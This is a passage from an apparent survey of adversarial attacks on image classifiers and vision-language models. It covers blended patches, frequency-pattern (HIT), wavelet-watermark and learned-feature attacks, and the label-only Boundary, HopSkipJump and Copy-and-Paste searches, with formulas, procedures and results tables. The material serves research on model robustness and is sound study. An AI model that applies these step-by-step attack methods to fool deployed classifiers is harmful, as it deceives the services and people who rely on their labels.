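Qraitem and colleagues report their main results for fully opaque overlays about a tenth of the image's size. When they lowered the opacity from 1.0 to 0.1, the attacks became less successful. The drop was largest for logos without text and smallest for plain text, perhaps because faint letters are easier for a model to recognize than faint emblems.

Half-transparent text can also cause errors without any search. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, printed the word "MARK" in black at an opacity of 0.5 on pages of text, charts and tables. They asked four vision-language models multiple-choice questions about the pages. In the worst case, a model lost 36% of its original accuracy, which would turn a score of 80% into about 51%. A plain rectangle in the same place did less harm than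 the word, so here too the effect depended on the content of the mark as well as on its covering part of the page.

Qwen2.5-VL never lost more than 7%. The test used only 100 document images, and answering questions about a page is a different task from labelling a photograph. Even so, the gap between models suggests that a model need not be sensitive to watermarks.

### Three ways to blend a patch into an aerial photograph

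In an appendix to *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023) blend patches into aerial photographs in three ways. The patches come from a generative network trained to produce misleading images, and their classifiers decide whether a photograph contains a building.

- Direct blending replaces the pixels under the patch, which is the same as α = 1.
- Alpha blending mixes the patch with the photograph at α = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.
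- Soft-light blending treats the patch as a diffuse light that brightens or darkens the photograph.

The paper gives no formula for soft light. A common version in image editing is

$$x = (1 - 2t)\,s^2 + 2t\,s$$

for a photograph value $s$ and a patch value $t$. A mid-grey patch (t = 0.5) changes nothing, a lighter one brightens the photograph and a darker one darkens it. Pure black and pure white in the photograph stay as they are, and no value can change by more than 0.25. If Lanier and colleagues used something similar, this would help explain why their soft-light patches looked less obtrusive.

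All three methods lowered the accuracy of a VGG-19 network, which was about 90% on unaltered photographs. Raising α in alpha blending lowered accuracy further but made the patch easier to see. Soft light lowered accuracy about as much as alpha blending. From example pictures, the researchers judged direct patches highly visible, with abrupt edges, and soft-light patches the most natural. They did not ask other viewers. In a preliminary test on MNIST, generated patches cut a network's accuracy from 99.1% to 32.1%, but the patches stood out clearly from the digits.

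Lanier and colleagues made patches with PGD and added them by direct blending only. They also ran ordinary PGD and FGSM attacks on a similar building classifier, using just 30 photographs.

| Perturbation size | Correct after PGD | Correct after FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| 0.3 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| 0.5 | 18 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| 1 | 12 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

These gradient attacks are implausibly weak. On pixels scaled to 0–1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the whole photograph, yet PGD left 12 labels unchanged. The researchers may have applied the budget after rescaling the pixels for the network, in which case 1 would be a change of roughly 0.22 on the 0–1 scale. That is still about seven times the budget of 8/255 at which AutoAttack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy. The PGD attack was probably badly set up, so these results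 cannot show whether blended patches rival gradient perturbations on aerial photographs.

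## Mixing only selected frequencies or features

A logo confines the second picture to one region of the source image. An attacker can also spread the second picture over the whole image but mix in only part of its content, such as its fine detail or the features that most affect a classifier's output.

### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across a picture. In the dog photograph, the change from dark grass to bright sky is low-frequency, and the hairs of the coat are high-frequency. The usual unit is cycles per image, the number of times brightness rises and falls from one side to the other. Blurring a picture keeps its low frequencies, and subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves the high ones. If a pixel has a value of 120 and its surroundings average 100, its low-frequency part is about 100 and its high-frequency part is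 about +20.

An attacker could blur the dog and add the fine detail of the ship. Whether people would still see a dog depends on how much detail the attacker replaces. Hybrid images combine the coarse part of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and people see the first photograph from a distance and the second close up. If the attacker replaced all the fine detail, anyone looking closely would see the ship.

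An attacker can alter an image more heavily at frequencies that people hardly use to recognise it. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues had 14 people and 76 networks sort low-contrast grey photographs into 16 categories. They added noise to one band of frequencies at a time and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. People relied on a band one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), typically centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image. In a picture 224 pixels across, one such cycle covers four to eight pixels. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide, so noise just outside the human band can mislead a network while people still recognise the picture.

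*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) also reports that networks pick up high-frequency components that people can barely perceive. *F-mixup* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) bases an attack on this difference between networks and people, in a setting where the attacker sees only the classifier's top label.

This does not fully explain why networks are vulnerable. Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it widens their frequency band even further. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that gradient perturbations computed on an ordinary network are spread evenly over all frequencies rather than limited to fine detail. These perturbations still have more high-frequency content than natural photographs, but removing high frequencies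 from the input does not make a network robust.

### The Hybrid Image Transformation attack

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, replace fine detail with a drawn pattern. The attack, HIT for short, has three steps:

1. Draw a pattern of 12 concentric circles with ordinary plotting software, shrink it, and repeat it in a 6 × 6 grid that covers the image.
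2. Blur the source image to get its low frequencies, subtract a blurred copy of the pattern from the pattern to get its high frequencies, and add the two results.
3. Clip the sum so that no pixel value differs from the source by more than ε.

If $p$ is the pattern and $B$ the blur, the result is

$$x = \text{clip}_{s,\varepsilon}\big(B(s) + \lambda\,(p - B(p))\big)$$

where λ sets the strength of the pattern and is normally 1. Take the pixel with a value of 120 and a blurred value of 100, and suppose that it lies on a white line of the pattern, with a value of 255 and a blurred value of 150. The sum is 100 + 105 = 205. With ε = 16 brightness levels, clipping brings it down to 136. On a dark part of the pattern, the pixel would go down to 104 instead.

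Where the pattern has strong contrast, each pixel changes by the full ε, as in FGSM, but the pattern rather than the gradient determines the direction of the change.

Clipping also keeps the source recognisable. The blur in step 2 is strong enough to remove most of the contrast in the band that people rely on, but pixel values must stay within 16 levels of the original, so much of the source's detail survives. However, viewers in tests by Sen and colleagues noticed an FGSM pattern at about a quarter of that change, so people would very probably notice the circles. Zhang and colleagues consider their images less conspicuous than those from three rival attacks, but they judged this from example pictures.

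### HIT beside transferred gradient attacks

HIT clips its perturbations, so it can be compared with gradient attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget, which is rarely possible for blends. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten test networks labelled correctly. All attacks were untargeted with ε = 16/255. The gradient attack in the table, the strongest transfer attack in the comparison, repeats FGSM with momentum, random image transformations and an adjustment that spreads each change over neighbouring pixels. The column headings show the substitute network, and figures in brackets are white-box results, where the substitute is also the target.

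| Network attacked | HIT | Gradient, via ResNet-152 | via DenseNet-121 | via Inception v3 | via VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 95% | 93% | 94% | 68% | (100%) |
| Inception v3 | 90% | 78% | 75% | (100%) | 47% |
| ResNet-152 | 88% | (100%) | 91% | 57% | 59% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89% | 96% | (100%) | 70% | 80% |
| WideResNet-101 | 79% | 98% | 89% | 58% | 57% |
| SENet | 70% | 86% | 81% | 52% | 65% |
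| PNASNet | 82% | 78% | 74% | 62% | 55% |
| SqueezeNet | 98% | 91% | 91% | 81% | 83% |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 97% | 87% | 85% | 67% | 64% |
| MobileNet v2 | 98% | 94% | 94% | 74% | 83% |
| Average without white-box results | 89% | 89% | 86% | 65% | 66% |

A drawing of circles thus did as well on average as a transferred gradient attack with the best substitute, and much better than one with a poor substitute. Simpler transfer attacks averaged between 29% and 67%. HIT was strongest on the small networks at the bottom of the table. The gradient attack did clearly better when the target resembled the substitute, as WideResNet-101 resembles ResNet-152. With white-box access, the gradient attack succeeded on practically every image, and the budget was far larger than it needed.

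An attacker who copies the pattern needs no model. But Zhang and colleagues chose circles over squares and rhombuses, and set the number of circles and the grid size, by comparing options on these ten networks, so the success rate might be lower on a network unlike any of them. On classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types, with a smaller budget of 10/255, HIT succeeded on 39% of images. Rival transfer attacks on the same classifiers averaged between 6% and 48%.

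With a larger budget of 25.5/255, HIT averaged 98%. The best earlier attack that needs neither the target model nor a ready-made substitute reached 69%, and it must first train its own substitute on a small set of images.

### Results on defended networks

The results on defended networks are mixed. The first three networks below were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses attacked images computed on other networks. The last three come from work on feature denoising, which filters a network's internal activations. The gradient attack is a related combination, computed on four substitutes at once, again with ε = 16/255.

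| Defended network | Wrong on unaltered images | Wrong under HIT | Wrong under the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ens3) | 2.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Inception v3 (ens4) | 3.1% | 61.9% | 69.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 (ens) | 0.8% | 47.7% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-152, baseline | 14.5% | 20.7% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-152, denoising | 11.5% | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, denoising | 8.7% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

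Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences have not achieved real security. The first three rows support this, but HIT raised the error rates of the last three networks by only five or six percentage points.

These tests also used different patterns, a 2 × 2 grid for the first three networks and a single large pattern for the others, because these sizes had worked best against them. Against the first three, fine rhombuses in a 7 × 7 grid succeeded on only 6.6% of images. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing what kind of defence a network has, but a true no-box attacker would not know this.

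Neither JPEG compression nor a light blur stopped the attack on ordinary networks. A blur as strong as the one used in HIT suppressed finely repeated patterns, but it made coarse ones more effective because it also removed details the networks needed.

### Circles work better than photographs

The most informative result about blending came when Zhang and colleagues replaced the circles with the fine detail of real photographs, again with a budget of 16/255.

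| Source of the fine detail | Average success |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a robin | 26% |
| Photograph of a Norfolk terrier | 33% |
| Photograph of a hen-of-the-woods mushroom | 37% |
| Photograph of a flower head | 39% |
| Drawn circles | 89% |

The researchers attribute the gap to the drawing's lines being continuous, close together and repeated across the image. Repetition matters, since one large copy of the circles succeeded on 65% of images and a 6 × 6 grid on 89%. The result also fits the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that their networks were most sensitive to directions that look like small patches of stripes.

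But contrast may explain part of the gap. Most fine detail in a photograph differs from its surroundings by only a few levels, so at λ = 1 it leaves much of the budget unused, while black lines on white reach the limit almost everywhere. Amplifying the photographs' detail until it also filled the budget would distinguish between the two explanations.

Removing the source's own detail contributed little. When Zhang and colleagues added the circles to the unblurred source, the success rate fell only from 89% to 85%. HIT therefore works mostly by adding a pattern and only slightly by replacing frequencies. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) fooled networks with an even simpler pattern, a single regular wave added to every image.

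The attacker has little control over the resulting label. ResNet-152 assigned "shower curtain" to 76% of the images it got wrong, or about two thirds of all images. Photographs of shower curtains often show similar repeated circles, which suggests that a suitable pattern could serve as a targeted attack. However, nobody seems to have drawn a pattern that reliably produces a chosen label such as "ship". Errors on other networks were spread over more labels, and the most common wrong label on SENet accounted for only 14% of errors.

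### Writing a second image into wavelet coefficients

A wavelet transform also separates coarse from fine content, but it preserves where the detail lies in the picture. In the simplest version, two neighbouring values of 100 and 110 become an average of 105 and a half-difference of 5. Applied along both rows and columns, the transform gives a coarse version of the picture and three sets of detail coefficients, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal changes. Repeating it on the coarse version gives coarser levels, and reversing the steps restores the picture.

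In *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2020) use this transform to hide one CIFAR-10 picture, the watermark, in another, the source. They apply the transform three times to the source and once to the watermark. In each colour channel, they multiply the watermark's coarse coefficients by an embedding strength. They add the result to the source's coarse coefficients, subtract it from all three sets of the source's detail coefficients, and reverse the transform.

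The embedding strength is 0.02 for red, 0.04 for green and 0.01 for blue, which roughly follows how much each colour contributes to perceived brightness. Xiang and colleagues chose these proportions to preserve the picture's brightness balance, but this puts the largest change in green, the colour to which people are most sensitive. They describe the embedding as almost invisible but give no norm or similarity score, so the size of the change cannot be compared with the perturbation budget of a gradient-based attack.

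The attack is untargeted and uses the classifier's output. For each source image, the attacker picks 1% of the 10,000 watermark pictures at random, embeds each one up to twice, and stops when the classifier first gives a wrong label. Success rates over eight networks averaged 95.47%, ranging from 89.77% on VGG19 to 98.71% on EfficientNetB0. The attack took an average of 1.17 seconds per image.

An attack that tries a hundred watermarks can have a high success rate even if each one rarely works. If the attempts were independent, a chance of about 3% per watermark would be enough for 95% success. The success rate of a single random watermark would be more informative about hidden blends.

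Xiang and colleagues also ran a control that used white pictures with Gaussian noise as watermarks, and it succeeded on 88.82% of images. That average appears to contain an error, because the total for one network, DenseNet121, is 80.79% although its rates for the ten classes average 90.2%. Correcting it raises the control's success rate to about 90%, so using real pictures added five to six percentage points. Most of the attack's success evidently does not depend on what the watermark shows.

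However, the control adds some structure as well as noise. A mostly white picture has nearly constant coarse coefficients, so embedding it tints the source and may also add a small repeating texture.

On ResNet50, the control succeeded on only 43% of cat pictures but on at least 94% of every other class. One possible explanation is that this network tends to classify the tinted pictures as cats, much as ResNet-152 classifies circles as shower curtains. A cat picture would then keep its label. Real pictures, which vary more, succeeded on 89% of the cats.

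A vision transformer was harder to fool than the other networks, even though it was less accurate on unaltered images. The attack success rate was 67% for real pictures and 53% for the control.

### Learned blends of target-class features

The attacks described so far choose what to mix in without computing gradients. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*, use gradients to decide which features of a target class to add, how strongly and where. Their attack, RFCoA, is targeted and mainly intended for pictures that a camera will photograph again. It mixes codes from an autoencoder, learning a separate weight for each part of the code. Schneider and Apruzzese had instead averaged such codes in fixed proportions, and found that this worked less well than averaging pixels.

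The attacker first encodes a picture of the target class, such as a ship, and adjusts the code until several substitute networks label the decoded picture "ship" even with noise added. The result, $f_t$, should contain features that survive small disturbances. The attacker then encodes the dog photograph as $f_c$ and uses gradients to compute a map $S$ of the features that matter most for its label. The mixed code is

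$$f = \alpha\circ f_t + (1-S)\circ f_c$$

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Here α is a whole list of learned weights instead of one number. The formula for $S$ applies a sigmoid to absolute values, which always gives at least 0.5, so the attack removes at least half of every source feature.

Decoding this mixture would produce a visibly changed picture. The attacker therefore blends the decoded picture $D(f)$ back into the source with a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel value:

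$$x = m\circ D(f) + (1-m)\circ s$$

The attacker adjusts α and $m$ together. One part of the loss raises the target label's probability and lowers the source label's. The other part makes the change harder to see:

$$w_3\lVert m\rVert_1 + w_4\,\text{TV}(m) - w_5\,\text{SSIM}(x,s)$$

The first term keeps the mask small. The second, total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values, and the third rewards similarity to the source. The attacker then multiplies the mask by a transparency factor $\tau$. As in a plain blend, there is a blend weight and a target image, but the weight, $\tau m$, varies from pixel to pixel, and the target image, $D(f)$, is made for the attack.

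Wang and colleagues tested RFCoA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target labels. They also printed 100 attacked pictures and photographed them from 10 cm away. The table shows targeted success rates on six of their twelve networks.

| Network | Used as a substitute | RFCoA, digital | RFCoA, printed | Best of four earlier attacks, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | 100% | 87% | 88% |
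| VGG-16 | yes | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| VGG-19 | no | 96% | 67% | 89% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | no | 65% | 60% | 33% |
| ResNet-101 | no | 59% | 38% | 51% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | no | 43% | 39% | 26% |

These are high rates for a targeted attack on networks that the attacker did not use, although VGG-19 is an easy case because it is so similar to VGG-16. The four earlier attacks were designed for the physical world, and some add conspicuous patches, so the comparison does not show how RFCoA compares with PGD at the same budget.

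RFCoA has no fixed budget. Wang and colleagues report better SSIM and LPIPS scores than for the earlier attacks. CleanSheet, the closest of these, scored 0.77 on SSIM and 0.25 on LPIPS. But RFCoA optimises SSIM directly, so a good SSIM score partly measures how well the optimisation worked. The added features are also meant to be perceptible in principle, which is why Wang and colleagues need the mask. They did not ask viewers whether the ship shows through.

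The average success rate on the substitutes stayed above 50% after adversarial training with a budget of 16/255, and also when a diffusion model cleaned the images first. This is consistent with the idea that adversarial training makes a network rely on more robust features, which an attacker can then imitate. But the training lasted only five epochs, and the result is weak evidence about robustness within a budget because the attack had no limit on the size of its changes.

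### Faint blends that leave the label alone

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack meant to change a classifier's explanation without changing its label. The explanation is a map that scores how much each pixel value contributed to the label. The paper is useful here because it reports how faint blends affect a classifier's confidence.

The attacker finds the label that the classifier ranks second for the source image and picks a target picture that the classifier assigns to that class with very high confidence. If the source shows a dog, the target might be a very typical cat. The attacker computes the cat picture's explanation and selects the share $k$ of values that counted most in favour of "cat". The attacker then replaces the source value $s$ with $(1-\alpha)s + \alpha t$ at those positions only, where $t$ is the target's value at the same position. Pesce and colleagues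 used blend weights $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 on ImageNet photographs.

The table shows the average change in the classifier's confidence in its original label, in percentage points, for the largest share tested ($k$ = 0.8). The explanation method was DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares each image with a set of reference images. The noise columns show the change when Gaussian noise was added instead.

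| Blend weight | ResNet-18, blend | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, blend | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.06 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.09 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.12 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.15 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 13.0 | 2.7 |

A blending weight of 0.03 is about what an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and it moved the confidence by less than three points. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack changed the label of every ImageNet picture they tried with an average budget of 0.006, a fifth as large. The gap is far too large for differences between the networks to explain.

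The choice of picture makes this stronger evidence. Pesce and colleagues wanted to preserve the label, but they started with a very typical example of the runner-up class, as an attacker trying to change the label would. However, they blended only values that favoured the runner-up class, so blending the whole picture could have a larger effect.

The blends changed confidence two to five times as much as noise did. This suggests that the second picture's content matters even when it is faint. But the noise left SSIM higher, so it was probably a smaller change to the image.

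The explanations changed far more than the confidence. At a blend weight of 0.03, the summed change was 67% of the original explanation's total for ResNet-18 and 121% for ViT-B16. Noise alone changed the explanations by 54% and 59%, so such explanations are fragile even without a deliberate attack. When Pesce and colleagues altered only the top 1% of values, noise changed ResNet-18's explanations slightly more than the blend did.

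An average can hide large effects on a few images. A 17-point drop in average confidence at a weight of 0.15 could mean that the classifier became a little less confident on every image, or that it lost nearly all its confidence on about one in six and gave them new labels. For those images, the crossing weight would be below 0.15.

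## Attacks that start from a target image and search back towards the source

At the crossing weight, the classifier labels the blend of the dog and the ship as "ship", but the blend is usually far from the dog photograph. An attacker can start from this blend and search for images that keep the label but are closer to the dog photograph. Gradient attacks instead start at the source image and move away from it until the label changes. Searching back towards the source requires only the classifier's top label, so researchers call these attacks label-only, hard-label or decision-based.

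### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Boundary Attack. For a targeted attack, the attacker begins with any photograph that the classifier labels "ship" and repeats four steps:

1. Draw random noise and scale it to a small share of the current distance from the source. Add it to the picture.
2. Adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the source as before. This sideways step changes the picture without bringing it closer.
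3. Move the picture a small part of the way straight towards the source.
4. Query the classifier. Keep the new picture if the label is still "ship", and otherwise return to the previous one.

An untargeted attack starts instead from a picture of pure noise that gets any label other than the source's.

The attacker also checks the label after step 2 to tune the step sizes. If the decision boundary is nearly flat at this scale, about half of the sideways steps should keep the label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attacker shortens them. The attack ends when the steps towards the source have shrunk nearly to zero.

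Step 3 is a plain blend with the source. Without the sideways steps, the picture would move along the line from the ship to the dog and stop at the crossing weight. In the toy classifier with three pixel values, the source picture was 0.50, 0.20, 0.80, and the blend changed the label at 0.70, 0.25, 0.70, an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 away. Suppose a sideways step leads to 0.71, 0.20, 0.71. The distance is still 0.23, but the "ship" logit now leads by 0.36 instead of 0. The picture can therefore move 55% of the way to the source before the label changes back, which reduces the distance to 0.10. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.040 away, so further steps would still help.

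### Results beside gradient attacks

Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images each, and three standard ImageNet networks with 250 images. They report the median squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. The table shows these results as ordinary ℓ2 distances, assuming the usual input size for each network. DeepFool is a gradient attack that treats the classifier as linear at each step and moves to the nearest boundary. All the attacks in the table were untargeted.

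| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack in every test except on MNIST, although it used only the model's predicted labels. Carlini and Wagner's attack also used gradients, so it could probably have found smaller changes if the researchers had tuned it instead of leaving it at its default settings.

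In the targeted tests, the gradient attack was ahead on all three networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.9 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Boundary Attack | 2.3 | 0.32 | 1.22 |

For two photographs at the typical distance of 130, a change of 1.22 is the size of a blend with a weight of 0.009.

The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so it needs many more queries than gradient-based attacks. For an untargeted attack on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million predictions. Many of those predictions go towards the last small reductions in the perturbation. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, Brendel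 and colleagues could see only the cat, but the classifier still labelled the image "Dalmatian".

Hiding the gradient does not stop the Boundary Attack. On networks with defensive distillation, FGSM failed completely, but the Boundary Attack's median distance rose only from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

The attack also worked on two commercial Clarifai models, which recognise brands and celebrities, but most of the changes were much larger. Brendel and colleagues report mean squared errors of 0.001 to 0.01, or typical changes of 8 to 25 brightness levels per value. They describe most of the results as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, which seems generous because viewers in the tests by Sen and colleagues noticed gradient patterns at two to four levels.

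### Estimating a gradient from labels

The Boundary Attack discards every random step that loses the label, although a lost label also tells the attacker something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both outcomes to estimate a gradient. Each round of their attack, HopSkipJump, has four steps:

1. Blend the current picture with the source and find the weight at which the label changes, by bisection.
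2. Add many small random changes to this boundary picture, one at a time, and query the classifier each time. Record +1 if the label is "ship" and −1 if it is not.
3. Multiply each random change by its +1 or −1 and take the average. Changes that favour "ship" count as they are and the others count in reverse, so the average points roughly along the gradient of the "ship" lead.
4. Move the picture in this direction, halving the step until the label is "ship". Then return to step 1.

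If $v$ is the estimated direction, scaled to length 1, one round gives

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha\,(x_k + \eta\,v)$$

This is the formula for a plain blend, with $x_k + \eta v$ in place of the target image. The first round blends the dog with an ordinary ship photograph. Every later round blends it with a picture that the attacker has improved by a gradient step. HopSkipJump therefore belongs to both families of attack, and the boundary between them is partly a matter of how many rounds the attacker runs. (The version for ℓ∞ budgets replaces the blend with clipping, which pulls every pixel value to within a shrinking distance of the source.)

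The gradient estimate is rough. Chen and colleagues start with 100 random changes per round and add more in later rounds. If the boundary is flat nearby, the estimate from 100 changes has a cosine with the true gradient of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on a 224 × 224 photograph. Both are about eight times the typical cosine of a single random direction, which is enough to make progress. The lower cosine on large photographs helps explain why attacking them takes so many more queries.

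Chen and colleagues prove that, with two labels and exact gradients, their rounds remove the inefficiency of a plain blend. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line from the source to the current picture then approaches 1. It must equal 1 at the nearest point on the boundary, but it can also equal 1 at a point that is nearest only within its neighbourhood.

The table shows median ℓ2 distances for targeted attacks with random target labels. For each source image, every attack started from the same randomly chosen photograph of the target class.

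| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Boundary Attack | 5.41 | 5.38 | 1.98 |
| MNIST, small network | HopSkipJump | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

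On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the average of 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner reached with gradients. On ImageNet, it was still far from their 0.96 after 25,000 queries. Untargeted attacks are far easier, and HopSkipJump reached 0.84 on the same ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries.

Image services limit the number of queries, and they may flag a stream of nearly identical pictures as fraud. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests a minute for Google's service at the time. At that rate, 25,000 queries take about 14 minutes, while the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million would take 11 hours for a single image. They also suggest that a classifier could return "unknown" for low-confidence inputs, which would widen the boundary and make it harder to trace.

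Adversarial training was a stronger defence than distillation. On an adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, using 50,000 queries per image. Repeated FGSM, with full access to the gradients, succeeded on 7.4%.

### Starting from a pasted patch

*Copy and Paste* (Brunner, Diehl and Knoll, 2019) changes only the starting point of an improved Boundary Attack. That attack normally starts from the target-class photograph closest to the source, which still differs from the source nearly everywhere, including in background that contributes little to the label. *Copy and Paste* instead cuts out the parts that matter most to the label, such as an animal's face, and pastes them onto the source.

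To find these parts, they compute a map of important pixels on a substitute network and smooth it heavily, so that the patch does not depend on details specific to that network. They make 50 candidates by pasting patches from several photographs at random sizes and positions, then test them on the attacked classifier, starting with those closest to the source. The classifier usually assigns the target label to one of the first ten.

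The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, random target labels and Inception v3. An attack counted as successful when the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89. The query counts include the queries used to find a starting point.

| Starting picture | Success by 1,000 queries | By 5,000 | By 15,000 | Median queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest photograph of the target class | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
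| Pasted patch | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, attack settings adjusted | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The new start alone cut the median number of queries by 72%. The paper's main result, a cut of 81%, also includes the effect of the adjusted settings.

The distance limit of 25.89 is loose. At this image size, it corresponds to a blend weight of about 0.15 and is six times the distance at which viewers noticed a PGD pattern on the macaw photograph. Some of the pasted pictures met the limit before any refinement. Brunner and colleagues sensibly conclude that a picture visibly containing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, and they recommend tests that allow a classifier to label several objects.

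### How much a plain blend overpays

If refinement can shrink a change to a tenth of its size without losing the label, the original change was ten times as large as it needed to be. The table lists pairs of distances from the source, one from an earlier stage of the attack and one from a later stage. The first three rows are single examples from *Copy and Paste*, where the attack starts from patches. The other rows give median distances for HopSkipJump after 1,000 and 20,000 queries, where the attack starts from blends of whole images.

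| Start | Distance before | Distance after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastiff patch on a Ford Model T | 36.22 | 9.04 | 4.0 |
| Lion patch | 29.51 | 5.50 | 5.4 |
| Garter snake patch on a wombat | 17.01 | 1.47 | 11.6 |
| Blend, MNIST | 3.26 | 1.96 | 1.7 |
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 2.53 | 0.21 | 12 |
| Blend, ImageNet | 72.0 | 10.95 | 6.6 |

These ratios are too low for blends, because a thousand queries had already improved the pictures in the "before" column, and on ImageNet the distance was still falling after 20,000. A better estimate for ImageNet uses the Boundary Attack's final targeted distance on VGG-19, 1.22. A blend of two typical photographs at a weight of 0.5 has a distance of 65, about 53 times as much. Carlini and Wagner's result on Inception v3 gave a ratio of about 90 at the same weight. Blending with a random photograph seems to change an ImageNet picture 50 to 90 times as much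 as necessary.

The true ratio may be higher. Other labels can appear along the line, so a random target label probably needs a weight above 0.5. HopSkipJump's median distance of 72 after 1,000 queries would correspond to a weight of 0.55, and the original blends were presumably no closer to the source.

On MNIST, the gap in perturbation size between blending and the best attacks is much smaller. The images have few pixel values, so choosing a direction carefully helps less, and even the best attacks need changes of nearly 2.

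The lion example also shows the disadvantage of starting from a whole photograph. The distance began at 152.68 and was still 22.37 after 10,000 queries, only slightly below the patch's starting distance of 29.51.

### Bad starts and hard cases

Brendel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack's result depended little on its starting point. Ten untargeted runs on one image ended at two different perturbations of similar size. In *RamBoAttack*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2021) tested targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 more thoroughly and found that the starting point did matter.

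A pair of source and starting images is called a hard case if the ℓ2 distance stays above a threshold, such as 0.9, after 50,000 queries. A distance of 0.9 is more than four times the median that HopSkipJump reached with 20,000 queries. In one hard case, turning a car into a "dog", even 100,000 queries did not help, although the same car was easily turned into a "bird". The best starting image also depended on the attack. For another car, the Boundary Attack worked better from one dog photograph, while HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, a related attack, worked better from a different one.

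Vo and colleagues attribute hard cases to boundary points that are closer to the source than all their neighbours but not the closest overall. An attacker who moves only in small steps cannot leave such a point. They also noticed that edges of the starting image often remained superimposed on the final picture, even after tens of thousands of queries.

RamBoAttack begins with HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT. When progress stalls, it switches to making small square blocks of pixels more like the source, a few blocks at a time, and keeps each change that preserves the label. This removes parts of the starting image that aren't needed to keep the label. The remaining parts tend to lie on the target's most distinctive features, much like the patches in *Copy and Paste*, but the attacker finds them without a substitute network. RamBoAttack left about a tenth as many hard cases as HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT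 at thresholds of 0.9 to 1.1, and about half as many at 0.7. Its results also varied less when its developers tried ten different starting images for each of 100 difficult sources.

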